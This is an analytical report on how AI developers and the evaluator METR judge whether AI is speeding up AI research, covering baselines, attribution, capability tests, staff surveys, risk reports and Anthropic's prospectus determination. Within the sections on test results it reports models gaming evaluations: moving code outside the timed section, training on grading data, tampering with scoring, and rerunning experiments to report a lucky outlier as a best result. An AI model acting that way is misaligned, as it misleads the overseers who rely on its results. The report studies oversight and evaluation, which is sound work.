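| "Historical rates", taken as every year since 2018 | 10.1 | 2.4 times |
| Fastest three generations without significant AI help (2022–2024) | 12 | 2.0 times |
| Expected in 2026 without AI | 10 | 2.4 times |

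The long baseline of 2018 to 2024 gives the highest speed-up figure because it includes the slow early years. Its main strength is that it averages out chance variation between models, but it also counts every later increase in pace as acceleration, including increases that had little to do with AI doing research. Todd reports that Epoch found faster progress on its own index starting in early 2024, when AI could do little research unaided.

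Using 2024 alone, as OpenAI does, excludes the slow years but bases the rate on very few models. A single strong release near the end of the year could raise the baseline by a third. Google's phrase "historical rates" allows any baseline from 1.3 to 2.4 in this example, so an assessor could report every score accurately and still conclude either that the rate had doubled or that it had not.

The fastest extended period without significant AI help is a demanding baseline, and it guards against mistaking an ordinary period of fast progress for a take-off. But the assessor has to decide when AI's help became significant. If that date moves a year earlier, to 2024, the fastest three generations are those of 2021 to 2023 and the speed-up rises to 2.5 times. Moving it a year later, to 2026, lowers the speed-up to 1.7 times. A policy could avoid disputes over the date by naming the last year that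 counts toward the baseline.

The expected pace without AI is a counterfactual baseline, so it has to be estimated. It comes closest to isolating AI's contribution, but the result is only as good as the estimate. If the analysts had estimated 14 points instead of 10, the speed-up would have been 1.7 times instead of 2.4. Anthropic's current wording requires a doubling against both this baseline and the fastest period, so that revision alone would mean the threshold was no longer met.

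### When AI only makes up for a slowdown

Historical and counterfactual baselines differ most when progress would have slowed without AI. In the next example, a developer has gained 12 points a year for a long time. Good ideas then become scarcer, while AI contributes more each year.

| Year | Points without AI | Points AI adds | Total | Compared with no AI | Compared with the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
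| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 1.3 times | 1.0 times |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 5.0 times | 2.5 times |

A threshold that requires a doubling is met in year 3 when measured against the counterfactual, but not until year 5 when measured against the past.

One reason to use the counterfactual is that it gives those two years of warning. By year 3, AI's contribution is growing quickly, although the overall pace of progress is flat, and the company depends on it. If staff discovered that the AI systems were tampering with their work, managers would be reluctant to remove the systems because doing so would halve the pace of progress.

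The case for the historical baseline is that the total pace of progress determines how quickly the rest of the world has to adapt, and in year 3 that pace hasn't changed. AI's contribution might also stop growing at that level, in which case the counterfactual threshold would have given a false alarm. A comparison with no AI also loses its meaning over time. A modern factory would produce almost nothing without electricity, but that doesn't mean its output is accelerating. As researchers forget how to work without AI, the pace they could manage without it will approach zero, and almost any progress will count as a doubling.

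A drafter can reduce that last problem by defining the counterfactual as a company that never had the tools, and so hired more engineers and spent its AI budget on something else. Comparing against a company that suddenly lost tools it relied on would overstate AI's contribution.

The two baselines can also disagree in the opposite direction. A company's pace might rise from 12 points to 24 mostly because it bought chips, when it would have reached 20 without AI. That is double its historical pace but only 1.2 times its pace without AI. Oversight gets harder, but the company has little evidence of self-improvement. Requiring both doublings, as Anthropic does, excludes this case as well as cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. That makes sense for precautions against a take-off, but either doubling alone is a better trigger for precautions about oversight, because people have more to check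 in both cases.

### Separating AI's contribution from other causes

A counterfactual requires an estimate of what caused the speed-up, and the main candidates need different evidence:

| Possible cause | Useful comparison | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Progress for a given increase in training compute, before and after the speed-up | Compute for each model, split between pretraining and reinforcement learning |
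| More staff or more experiments | Growth in each against its earlier trend | Monthly staff numbers by role; chips assigned to experiments |
| A new method | Small models trained with and without it | The date, measured gain and origin of each major improvement |
| AI doing or assisting research | The same work by teams using newer and older models | Logs of AI use, completion times and, ideally, random assignment |

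Todd considered four possible explanations for Mythos Preview scoring above trend on Anthropic's index: (1) the result was a fluke or a case of catching up, (2) Anthropic did an unusually large training run, (3) the model learned general skills for long tasks, or (4) AI sped up the researchers. Todd thought the first two were most plausible, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested the model was about five times as large.

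The explanations lead to different predictions. After a single large increase in compute, scores should jump and then rise at the old pace. If AI is speeding up research, they should keep rising faster than before. Both may be happening. In dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits METR's published data on Anthropic quite well. It takes several more models to tell such patterns apart, so an assessor who has to decide quickly will also need internal data.

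Gains from reinforcement learning are especially hard to classify. It has helped most where a computer can check the answers, which is also where Epoch found its acceleration. Part of the gain can happen only once. A developer that raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1% to 50% gets fifty times as much of it from the same budget, but can then at most double that amount without a bigger budget. This gain would look like a change of pace even if AI had done none of the research. But AI systems may have written many of the training tasks, and that part of the gain does count as AI's contribution. Separating the two requires a record of who or what produced each improvement.

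Random assignment would give the clearest evidence. A company could limit some teams to last year's model for a month and compare how many experiments they and the other teams finish. This would slow the company's progress somewhat. The limited teams would also share code and ideas with colleagues who had better tools, so the measured difference would be too small. But a month would be long enough to include planning and failed attempts, which short trials on a single task leave out.

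Even perfect data would not give a unique figure for AI's share of a speed-up, because the causes multiply each other. Under the square-root rule from the previous section, doubling research labour makes algorithmic progress 1.41 times as fast, and doubling both labour and the chips used for experiments makes it twice as fast. If AI supplied the extra labour, it gets 41% of the gain when an assessor counts labour first and 59% when the assessor counts chips first. Averaging the two orders gives 50%. A policy that asks whether a speed-up is "substantially" due to AI should specify which method to use, since a reasonable assessor could otherwise put AI's share above or below half.

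AI's share can also change within a year. METR's tentative figure of 80% for Anthropic applies to the acceleration in October 2026, and Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. An average over the year would understate AI's current share, so the policy should also specify the period.

People with access to the data may still disagree about what it shows. METR saw Anthropic's compute, staffing figures, employee surveys and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted still had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together.

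## Testing a model against a job description

Testing whether a model could take over a researcher's job looks easier than testing whether the pace of progress has doubled, because an assessor can give the model some of the work and check the results. Developers have mostly used such tests to show that a model can't do the job. They choose tasks that anyone in the job should manage, estimate how long skilled people need for them, and set a score that a competent person would reach. A model that falls short can't do the job, but if it reaches the score, staff have to judge whether it can, because the tests cover only part of the job.

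Anthropic concluded in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 did not meet its entry-level researcher threshold. By February 2026, its models had passed most of the tests, and the company was relying largely on staff opinions to judge whether they met the threshold.

### Anthropic's research tasks

Anthropic used two suites of tasks. In the first, the model had to speed up machine-learning code or train small models. The second contained scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on, along with exercises from training materials for alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic published these scores in its system card (a report on a new model's capabilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview:

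| Task | Human reference | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 4 times = 1 hour; 200 times = 8 hours; 300 times = 40 hours | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |
| Forecasting a time series (lower is better) | Under 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up language-model training | Over 4 times = 4–8 hours | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times |
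| Training a four-legged robot | Over 12 = 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a new kind of compiler | 90% = 40 hours | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Second suite | 0.6 = entry-level researcher | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

The hours are Anthropic's estimates of how long a person would need to reach each score. Opus 4.5 was already far above the references of four to eight hours, and it narrowly passed the second suite. It fell short only of the 40-hour references, which represent a week of work by a skilled person. Mythos Preview passed all three of those except the compiler task. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided evidence that a model was below the threshold, and it did not use them in its decision.

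A test can stop being useful in two ways. On some of the tasks that Anthropic stopped reporting, recent models all scored so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguished between them. On the second suite, scores could still rise from 0.65 to 1, but the models had passed the reference score, which was based on the designer's judgment. Such a test can still track improvement, but it can't show that a model is unable to do the job.

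The result also depends on the tools the assessor gives the model. On the low-level code task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard software, less than a person was estimated to achieve in a day. With experimental software, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up, well above the estimate for a person working for a week. An assessor who tried only the standard software would have badly underestimated the model.

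Cheating can make a model's score overstate its ability. Mythos Preview moved the slow part of a training program outside the section that Anthropic timed. In the forecasting task, it found Anthropic's grading data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts and had people check all the top scores. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it found that the model had tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at one task.

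### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has also had to replace its tests. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported nearly perfect scores on 18 coding problems from its interviews for research engineers, but cautioned that those problems take about an hour, while real research projects take from a month to more than a year. The evidence against rating the models High came from harder tests. o3 reproduced 44% of a sample of code changes by OpenAI's staff and scored 18% on a test of replicating 20 published AI papers from scratch.

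By July 2026, OpenAI had dropped two later tests. One was nearly saturated, and the other contained some problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. Unsolvable problems are dangerous in a test meant to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, because they lower every model's score and make the threshold look further away than it is.

The new suite, which OpenAI first used for its GPT-5.6 models, has five tests. They vary in how directly they compare a model with a person:

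- **Debugging:** the model has to fix the 41 research bugs mentioned earlier, all of which OpenAI's researchers had already solved.
- **Small-scale training:** the model gets one chip. The best human solution removes 72% of the original training time, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast.
- **Further training:** the model has five hours and one chip to improve an existing open model. It gets full marks for matching the version that has already been trained to follow instructions.
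- **Low-level code:** OpenAI compares the speed of the model's programs with a baseline.
- **Competitions:** the model attempts 72 machine-learning problems. OpenAI ranks its answers against strong solutions that it generated with extra computing power, so the score doesn't directly compare the model with people.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on debugging, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This was below the score that would suggest the High level, but OpenAI did not publish that threshold, which could be anywhere from 33 to 41 bugs. With only 41 bugs, chance alone could also move the result by about 13 percentage points either way.

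It is also unclear what a human score on this test would be. As a group, the researchers would score 100%, but one researcher working on unfamiliar code might do worse than Astra. OpenAI could find out by giving some of the bugs to researchers who hadn't seen them. The comparison might still favour people, because the test leaves out any bugs that OpenAI's staff never solved but a model might have solved.

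OpenAI also had an outside assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol from METR. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon but found so much cheating that it did not consider the result reliable. It relied instead on other test results and on incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment helps rule out OpenAI's Critical level, but it provides little evidence about whether the model reaches High, which a model can do by making human researchers more productive.

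### The February 2026 risk report

Opus 4.6 reached the limits of Anthropic's tests. It passed the second suite with a score of 0.613 and reached or nearly reached the maximum on most of the first, though it solved fewer than half of 45 difficult software problems. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff.

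Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff surveyed thought the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and software around it. They said it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the organisational knowledge to set priorities. They estimated that it made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead based on a staff survey, but thought every other developer's system was worse.

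Anthropic's argument had three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher, so it is far from replacing the whole research staff.
2. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, so the model can't automate those either.
3. A model that can't fully automate research poses little risk of this kind.

The survey is relevant only to the first step. It also tested the model against a job that Anthropic had just removed from its policy. Under version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted that month, the question was whether a model could fit two years of progress into one. On that question, Anthropic had only a brief, low-confidence statement that progress had been fairly steady over the past year.

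### METR's review

METR began an external review in March and published it in May as *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

METR first criticized the survey's answer options. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, Anthropic would have got the same result as if they had all thought it impossible, so the survey can't support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

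METR also objected to the wording. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, its introduction described the survey as a main input to the decision, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Staff could easily tell which answer would be convenient. METR considered both this and the small sample minor problems.

Five of the 16 had at first given the model at least an even chance. Anthropic followed up with only those five, and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had wrongly counted the missing answer as a no. The correct count after the follow-up was 15 people who chose "unlikely"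 and one who did not answer.

If a company follows up only on inconvenient answers, the total will probably move in one direction. Some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the threshold, but nobody asked them. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by following up with everyone or with a random sample.

METR doubted that even a well-worded survey would have settled the question, because its own trials with software developers had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. Respondents had the even harder task of predicting how much new tools would improve a model they had barely used.

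METR's objections to the rest of the argument would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had given no reason to think that AI research would become dangerous to automate before fields such as biology or hacking. METR thought it probably would, but wanted an explicit argument. The third step was weaker, because AI could make progress much faster without replacing the research staff if it carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

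METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the risk report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a whole field of research. That is good evidence, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and a developer deciding whether a release is safe can't draw on months of public use that haven't happened yet.

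### How Anthropic responded

During the review, Anthropic gave METR more evidence, including an analysis of how staff used the model, scores on a capabilities index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this made the risk look lower but still thought it needed the outside evidence.

METR also expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the risk report, and wrote a second version of its review to account for them. Anthropic would make clear that one person had not answered the key question, and would add that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Neither correction affected METR's main criticisms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redacting sensitive information.

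Anthropic addressed the objection about speed in the Mythos Preview card, which came out after METR had sent the company a draft list of its disagreements. It accepted that a model could in principle speed up progress dramatically without replacing most researchers, but considered this unlikely by default. Anthropic reasoned that because so many talented people and chips already go into improving models, a dramatic acceleration would require either an AI able to do many senior research jobs or one with extreme abilities in a few important areas. It expected that staff would readily notice such extreme abilities.

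This may have been right about Mythos Preview, but it did not hold up well as a general assumption. By October METR had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, while people still directed the research. A developer that treats surviving senior jobs as evidence against acceleration could therefore miss it.

### Judgment in place of tests

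Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because, in its staff's everyday experience, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. This was a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, since the model did so well on every task defined clearly enough to serve as a test.

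The company published three examples of the model's failures instead. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and a requested "triple-check" found four more. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how a piece of Anthropic's own software worked, when one quick test would have settled the question.

The third example shows why test scores can be misleading. After optimising a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as a new best result. A researcher who did this would harm their team, because colleagues would build on a gain that didn't exist. But Anthropic's low-level code task counts the best speed-up, so the same behaviour could raise a model's score.

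Examples like these can explain a judgment but can't show that it's correct, because Anthropic chose them as representative and anyone could compile a similar list about a competent junior researcher. To compare the model with that researcher, an assessor would need to know how often each makes such mistakes and how much time other people spend finding them. Anthropic reported that several employees had worked full-time for months on problems of this kind, which makes it less likely that better instructions would have solved them.

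An outside partner tested early versions of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Opus 4.6 found two of them and Mythos Preview found four. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it was short of time, and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem was unusually suitable for AI because it was well defined and gave quick feedback.

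In the spring survey of 18 staff, five gave Mythos Preview at least an even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic suspected that this number would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it didn't. The fairest comparison with February is therefore between the initial answers. These hardly changed, from 5 of 16 for Opus 4.6 to 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview did much better on almost every test. Either the extra ability was not the kind the job required, or the survey was too crude to detect it.

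For the next models, Anthropic often relied on comparisons. In May, it concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. In July, it found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Comparing models saves work, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one. Mythos 5 was more capable, and Anthropic judged it "well below the capability level of our human engineers" in AI research. METR's tests were consistent with that. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report.

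### What a failure or a pass can establish

For a failed test to show that a model can't do a job, the job must require the tested task. Mythos Preview still fell short of the 40-hour reference for the compiler, but few researchers at Anthropic need to write a compiler, so the failure revealed little about whether the model could replace them. The assessor also has to show that people can do the task under the same conditions, that the model had the best available tools and enough time, and that it was trying to succeed.

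Passing is weaker evidence, even when the tasks are well chosen. The easiest tasks to score are well defined and have answers that a computer can check, and models are best at that kind of work. The rest of the job includes deciding what a vague request means, noticing suspicious results, and knowing when to abandon an idea.

It is also statistically easier to rule a model out than to show that it qualifies. Suppose entry-level researchers finish 80% of a type of week-long project, and a model attempts 20 such projects. A model as good as the researchers would finish ten or fewer in less than one in 300 such tests, so a result of ten is strong evidence that the model is worse. But if it finishes 16, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and at 56% it would fail more than twice as often as the researchers.

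A developer could build better tests from the weaknesses its staff report. Anthropic's staff named six in Mythos Preview: managing vague week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste, checking its own work, following instructions, and reasoning carefully about evidence. To test how well a model checks its work, an assessor could plant errors in a project's materials and count how many reach the final report. To test its reasoning about evidence, the assessor could give it noisy measurements and see whether it reports the typical result or the luckiest one. Junior researchers should do the same exercises, with graders who don't know whose work they are reading.

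Such tests are expensive, and models may pass them within a year too. A developer should therefore decide in advance what it will do if a model passes every test. The policy could require the developer to treat the job as replaceable unless it can name a necessary part of the work that the model still fails at. Otherwise, each test that models outgrow leaves more of the decision to the judgment of the company that wants to release the model.

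## Judging whether progress has doubled

To judge whether a company's progress has doubled, which no test of a model can show, an assessor has to estimate the current pace and a baseline, then decide how much of the difference AI caused. Anthropic's 2026 attempt is a useful example, partly because METR examined much of the same evidence and published its own conclusions.

### The August estimate

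Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the models the company had by July 15, including an internal model called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described Model 2 as apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best Mythos model.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI was a key reason the faster pace had continued into the summer.

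The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator (a measure that should move before benchmark scores do) implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

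METR's point about the wording is fair. Telling 1.97 apart from 2 would require measuring the pace to within 1.5%, and estimates of this kind can easily be wrong by a third. Anthropic had some reason to choose the lower description, since it suspected its estimate was too high. But readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic thought the pace might have passed it.

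METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. These views are compatible, because someone who puts the chance at 40% would find a crossing plausible but still think it probably had not happened.

How a company responds to a 40% chance that it has crossed a threshold depends on where its policy puts the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2024 policy would probably have treated such a close call as a crossing, but under the current policy the August estimate triggered nothing.

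### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on its broader assessment from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models and mostly used them to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, figures on AI use, and metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, including the compute used for each. METR also saw the company's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. This was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and could not check the scores with its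 own tests.

One especially useful record was the date each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. An outsider who sees only public launches might date a jump in capability months after the model had started helping with research.

Interviews with about 15 employees suggested some reasons for the speed-up. One researcher said that before AI, some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of coding, but staff now tried far more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The twelvefold uplift that staff reported came from informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

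### An estimate of about two

Most of METR's team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied on benchmark evidence from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and on other evidence that it could not publish.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
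| Alternative analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made almost 23 months of progress in a year. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, such as how task difficulty is distributed. Changing those assumptions produced the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Reporting only the main analysis would therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

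Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

News reports and commentary described the baseline differently. Cotra compared the latest year with the previous twelve months, while AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's baseline was the 19 months from March 2024. The difference matters because the pace changed around October 2025, almost exactly a year before METR finished, so "a year ago" could mean the pace just before or just after that change.

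The figure of 1.9 was still higher than most earlier estimates. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, and at about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 partly reflects better data, so it doesn't show that the pace itself rose that much in a few weeks.

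METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate was subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

### Three versions of the prospectus

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. A prospectus has to warn investors about material risks, and this one warns that the company "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards.

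On November 2, Anthropic amended the warning to say that it had in the past identified such an acceleration only after the fact. It added that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company based this on internal estimates and expectations for future models, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The company had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering policy changes to preserve human control.

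METR published its two documents on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic filed its second amendment, in which it declared the threshold met and removed the statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic was still assessing the underlying data and "evaluating the implications", and it promised further reports. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

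A prospectus is an unusual place to announce a safety decision, and its legal purpose probably affected the wording. Investors can sue a company for omitting a material risk, which gives it a reason to disclose risks early. But faster research was also part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. The determination was therefore not purely against the company's interests, and its appearance in a legal filing doesn't show whether the estimate was too high or too low.

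### Why the newest model had not met the threshold

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated November 9, one day before the determination. In it, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic also planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

The card assesses one model, while the filing covers the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Because the policy accepts an expected doubling, a forecast can be enough to meet the threshold before any finished model has doubled the pace. Suppose Anthropic's pace is 1.7 times its baseline, and it forecasts that the next two models will raise this to 2.3. Anthropic could then truthfully report both that its newest model had not doubled the pace and that the company had met the threshold.

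Allowing forecasts makes sense because a capabilities index shows an acceleration only after it has begun. Anthropic admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration, which is a good reason not to wait for the index.

Outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen. A policy could address this by requiring developers to give an evaluator each major model's expected index score and date before training it. If the index normally rises 10 points a year, a developer expecting progress to double would forecast a rise of 20. The evaluator could later publish how far off the forecasts were without revealing the methods behind them.

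### The policy's conditions and the public evidence

A model can meet Anthropic's threshold in either of two ways. The first, being able to replace the company's whole research staff, clearly did not apply, since according to the card Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. The determination therefore depends on the second, dramatic acceleration, for which the policy sets several conditions.

METR's estimate covers Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks. If the policy uses "AI aggregate capabilities" to mean Anthropic's own progress, the relevant figure is about 1.9 or 2. If it means AI in general, the figure of 1.4 from all developers' models may be more relevant, and nobody has yet observed a doubling. Either way, the evidence is much weaker for open-ended work, such as deciding what to try next.

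**Double the pace expected without significant AI contributions.** METR's two main figures give a rough answer when combined. Let *s* be the speed-up over the old pace and *a* the share of the increase that AI caused. If the other causes would have added the rest without AI, then:

speed-up due to AI = *s* / (1 + (1 − *a*) × (*s* − 1))

| Speed-up over the old pace | AI caused half of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
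|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |

METR's central figures imply that AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is less than a doubling, and close to the 1.7 that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one for AI's effect to be a doubling. But the table's figures hold only if progress without AI would have been at least as fast as before. If ideas were getting scarce enough to slow it by 5%, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would mean that AI had doubled the pace.

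Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double the fastest pace sustained without such contributions from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. METR's baseline is an average over 19 months, which could include both slow and fast periods. If Anthropic's best three generations improved a fifth faster than that average, the speed-up would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

The acceleration in late 2025 makes this baseline even harder to choose. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in the acceleration. If Anthropic counted late 2025 as a period without significant AI contributions, its fastest earlier pace could be close to its current one, and progress would be far from double. It should leave the period out if AI was already contributing significantly, or if the period was too short to cover three generations. The public figures don't settle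 whether to include the period, and that choice could determine whether anyone has observed a doubling.

**"Observe or expect".** Observation alone leaves the two doublings in doubt, so Anthropic's reliance on expectations is understandable. The forecast it needs is not extreme either. If AI was making progress 1.6 times as fast in October, that multiple would have to grow by only a quarter to reach 2. METR gives a single slope for the whole year, so we can't tell from it whether the pace was still rising at the end. If the pace had risen steadily from 1 and averaged 1.9, it would have ended the year at 2.8.

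**A plausible link to automation.** This is the easiest condition to meet, because the policy requires only that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's estimate of 80% is enough. Tadepalli allows for extra research chips and puts AI's share below half, but many people would still call that share substantial.

Tadepalli's argument also raises the question of what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because of AI, their effect counts as AI's in a comparison with a world without AI, but is attributed to the chips in an accounting by inputs. Anthropic's policy distinguishes automation from added compute but has no rule for compute that a company adds because of automation. The distinction matters less to a regulator than which remedy to choose, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours limits on research compute.

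**Further acceleration seems more likely than not, at least for a while.** METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that better models will speed up researchers more, and so lead to still better models. Progress kept accelerating in only about half of Tadepalli's earlier simulations, but those added no staff or chips, whereas Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, by Mowshowitz's count.

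The public evidence makes Anthropic's determination reasonable, but it doesn't show that progress had already doubled in the way the policy requires, so the determination also depends on the company's forecasts.

### Had Anthropic crossed it already?

On November 6, four days before the determination, Cotra compared METR's public assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

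Cotra argued that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. The argument is persuasive if METR's baseline is close to the fastest pace Anthropic had previously sustained, but less so if the slow stretch before late 2025 pulled the baseline down. Anthropic reached the same conclusion days later but relied on expectations, so its conclusion doesn't confirm that the doubling had already happened.

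Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa quotes him as writing that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Under the policy, McCandlish is responsible for judgment calls on interpretation, so his uncertainty directly affects the determination.

Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that others were surprised. People inside the labs had been warning for some time that progress was speeding up, and he had already taken those warnings into account. The warnings are useful evidence that something had changed, but they can't be used to tell a speed-up of 1.6 from one of 2, and the threshold depends on that difference.

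### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. According to METR, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

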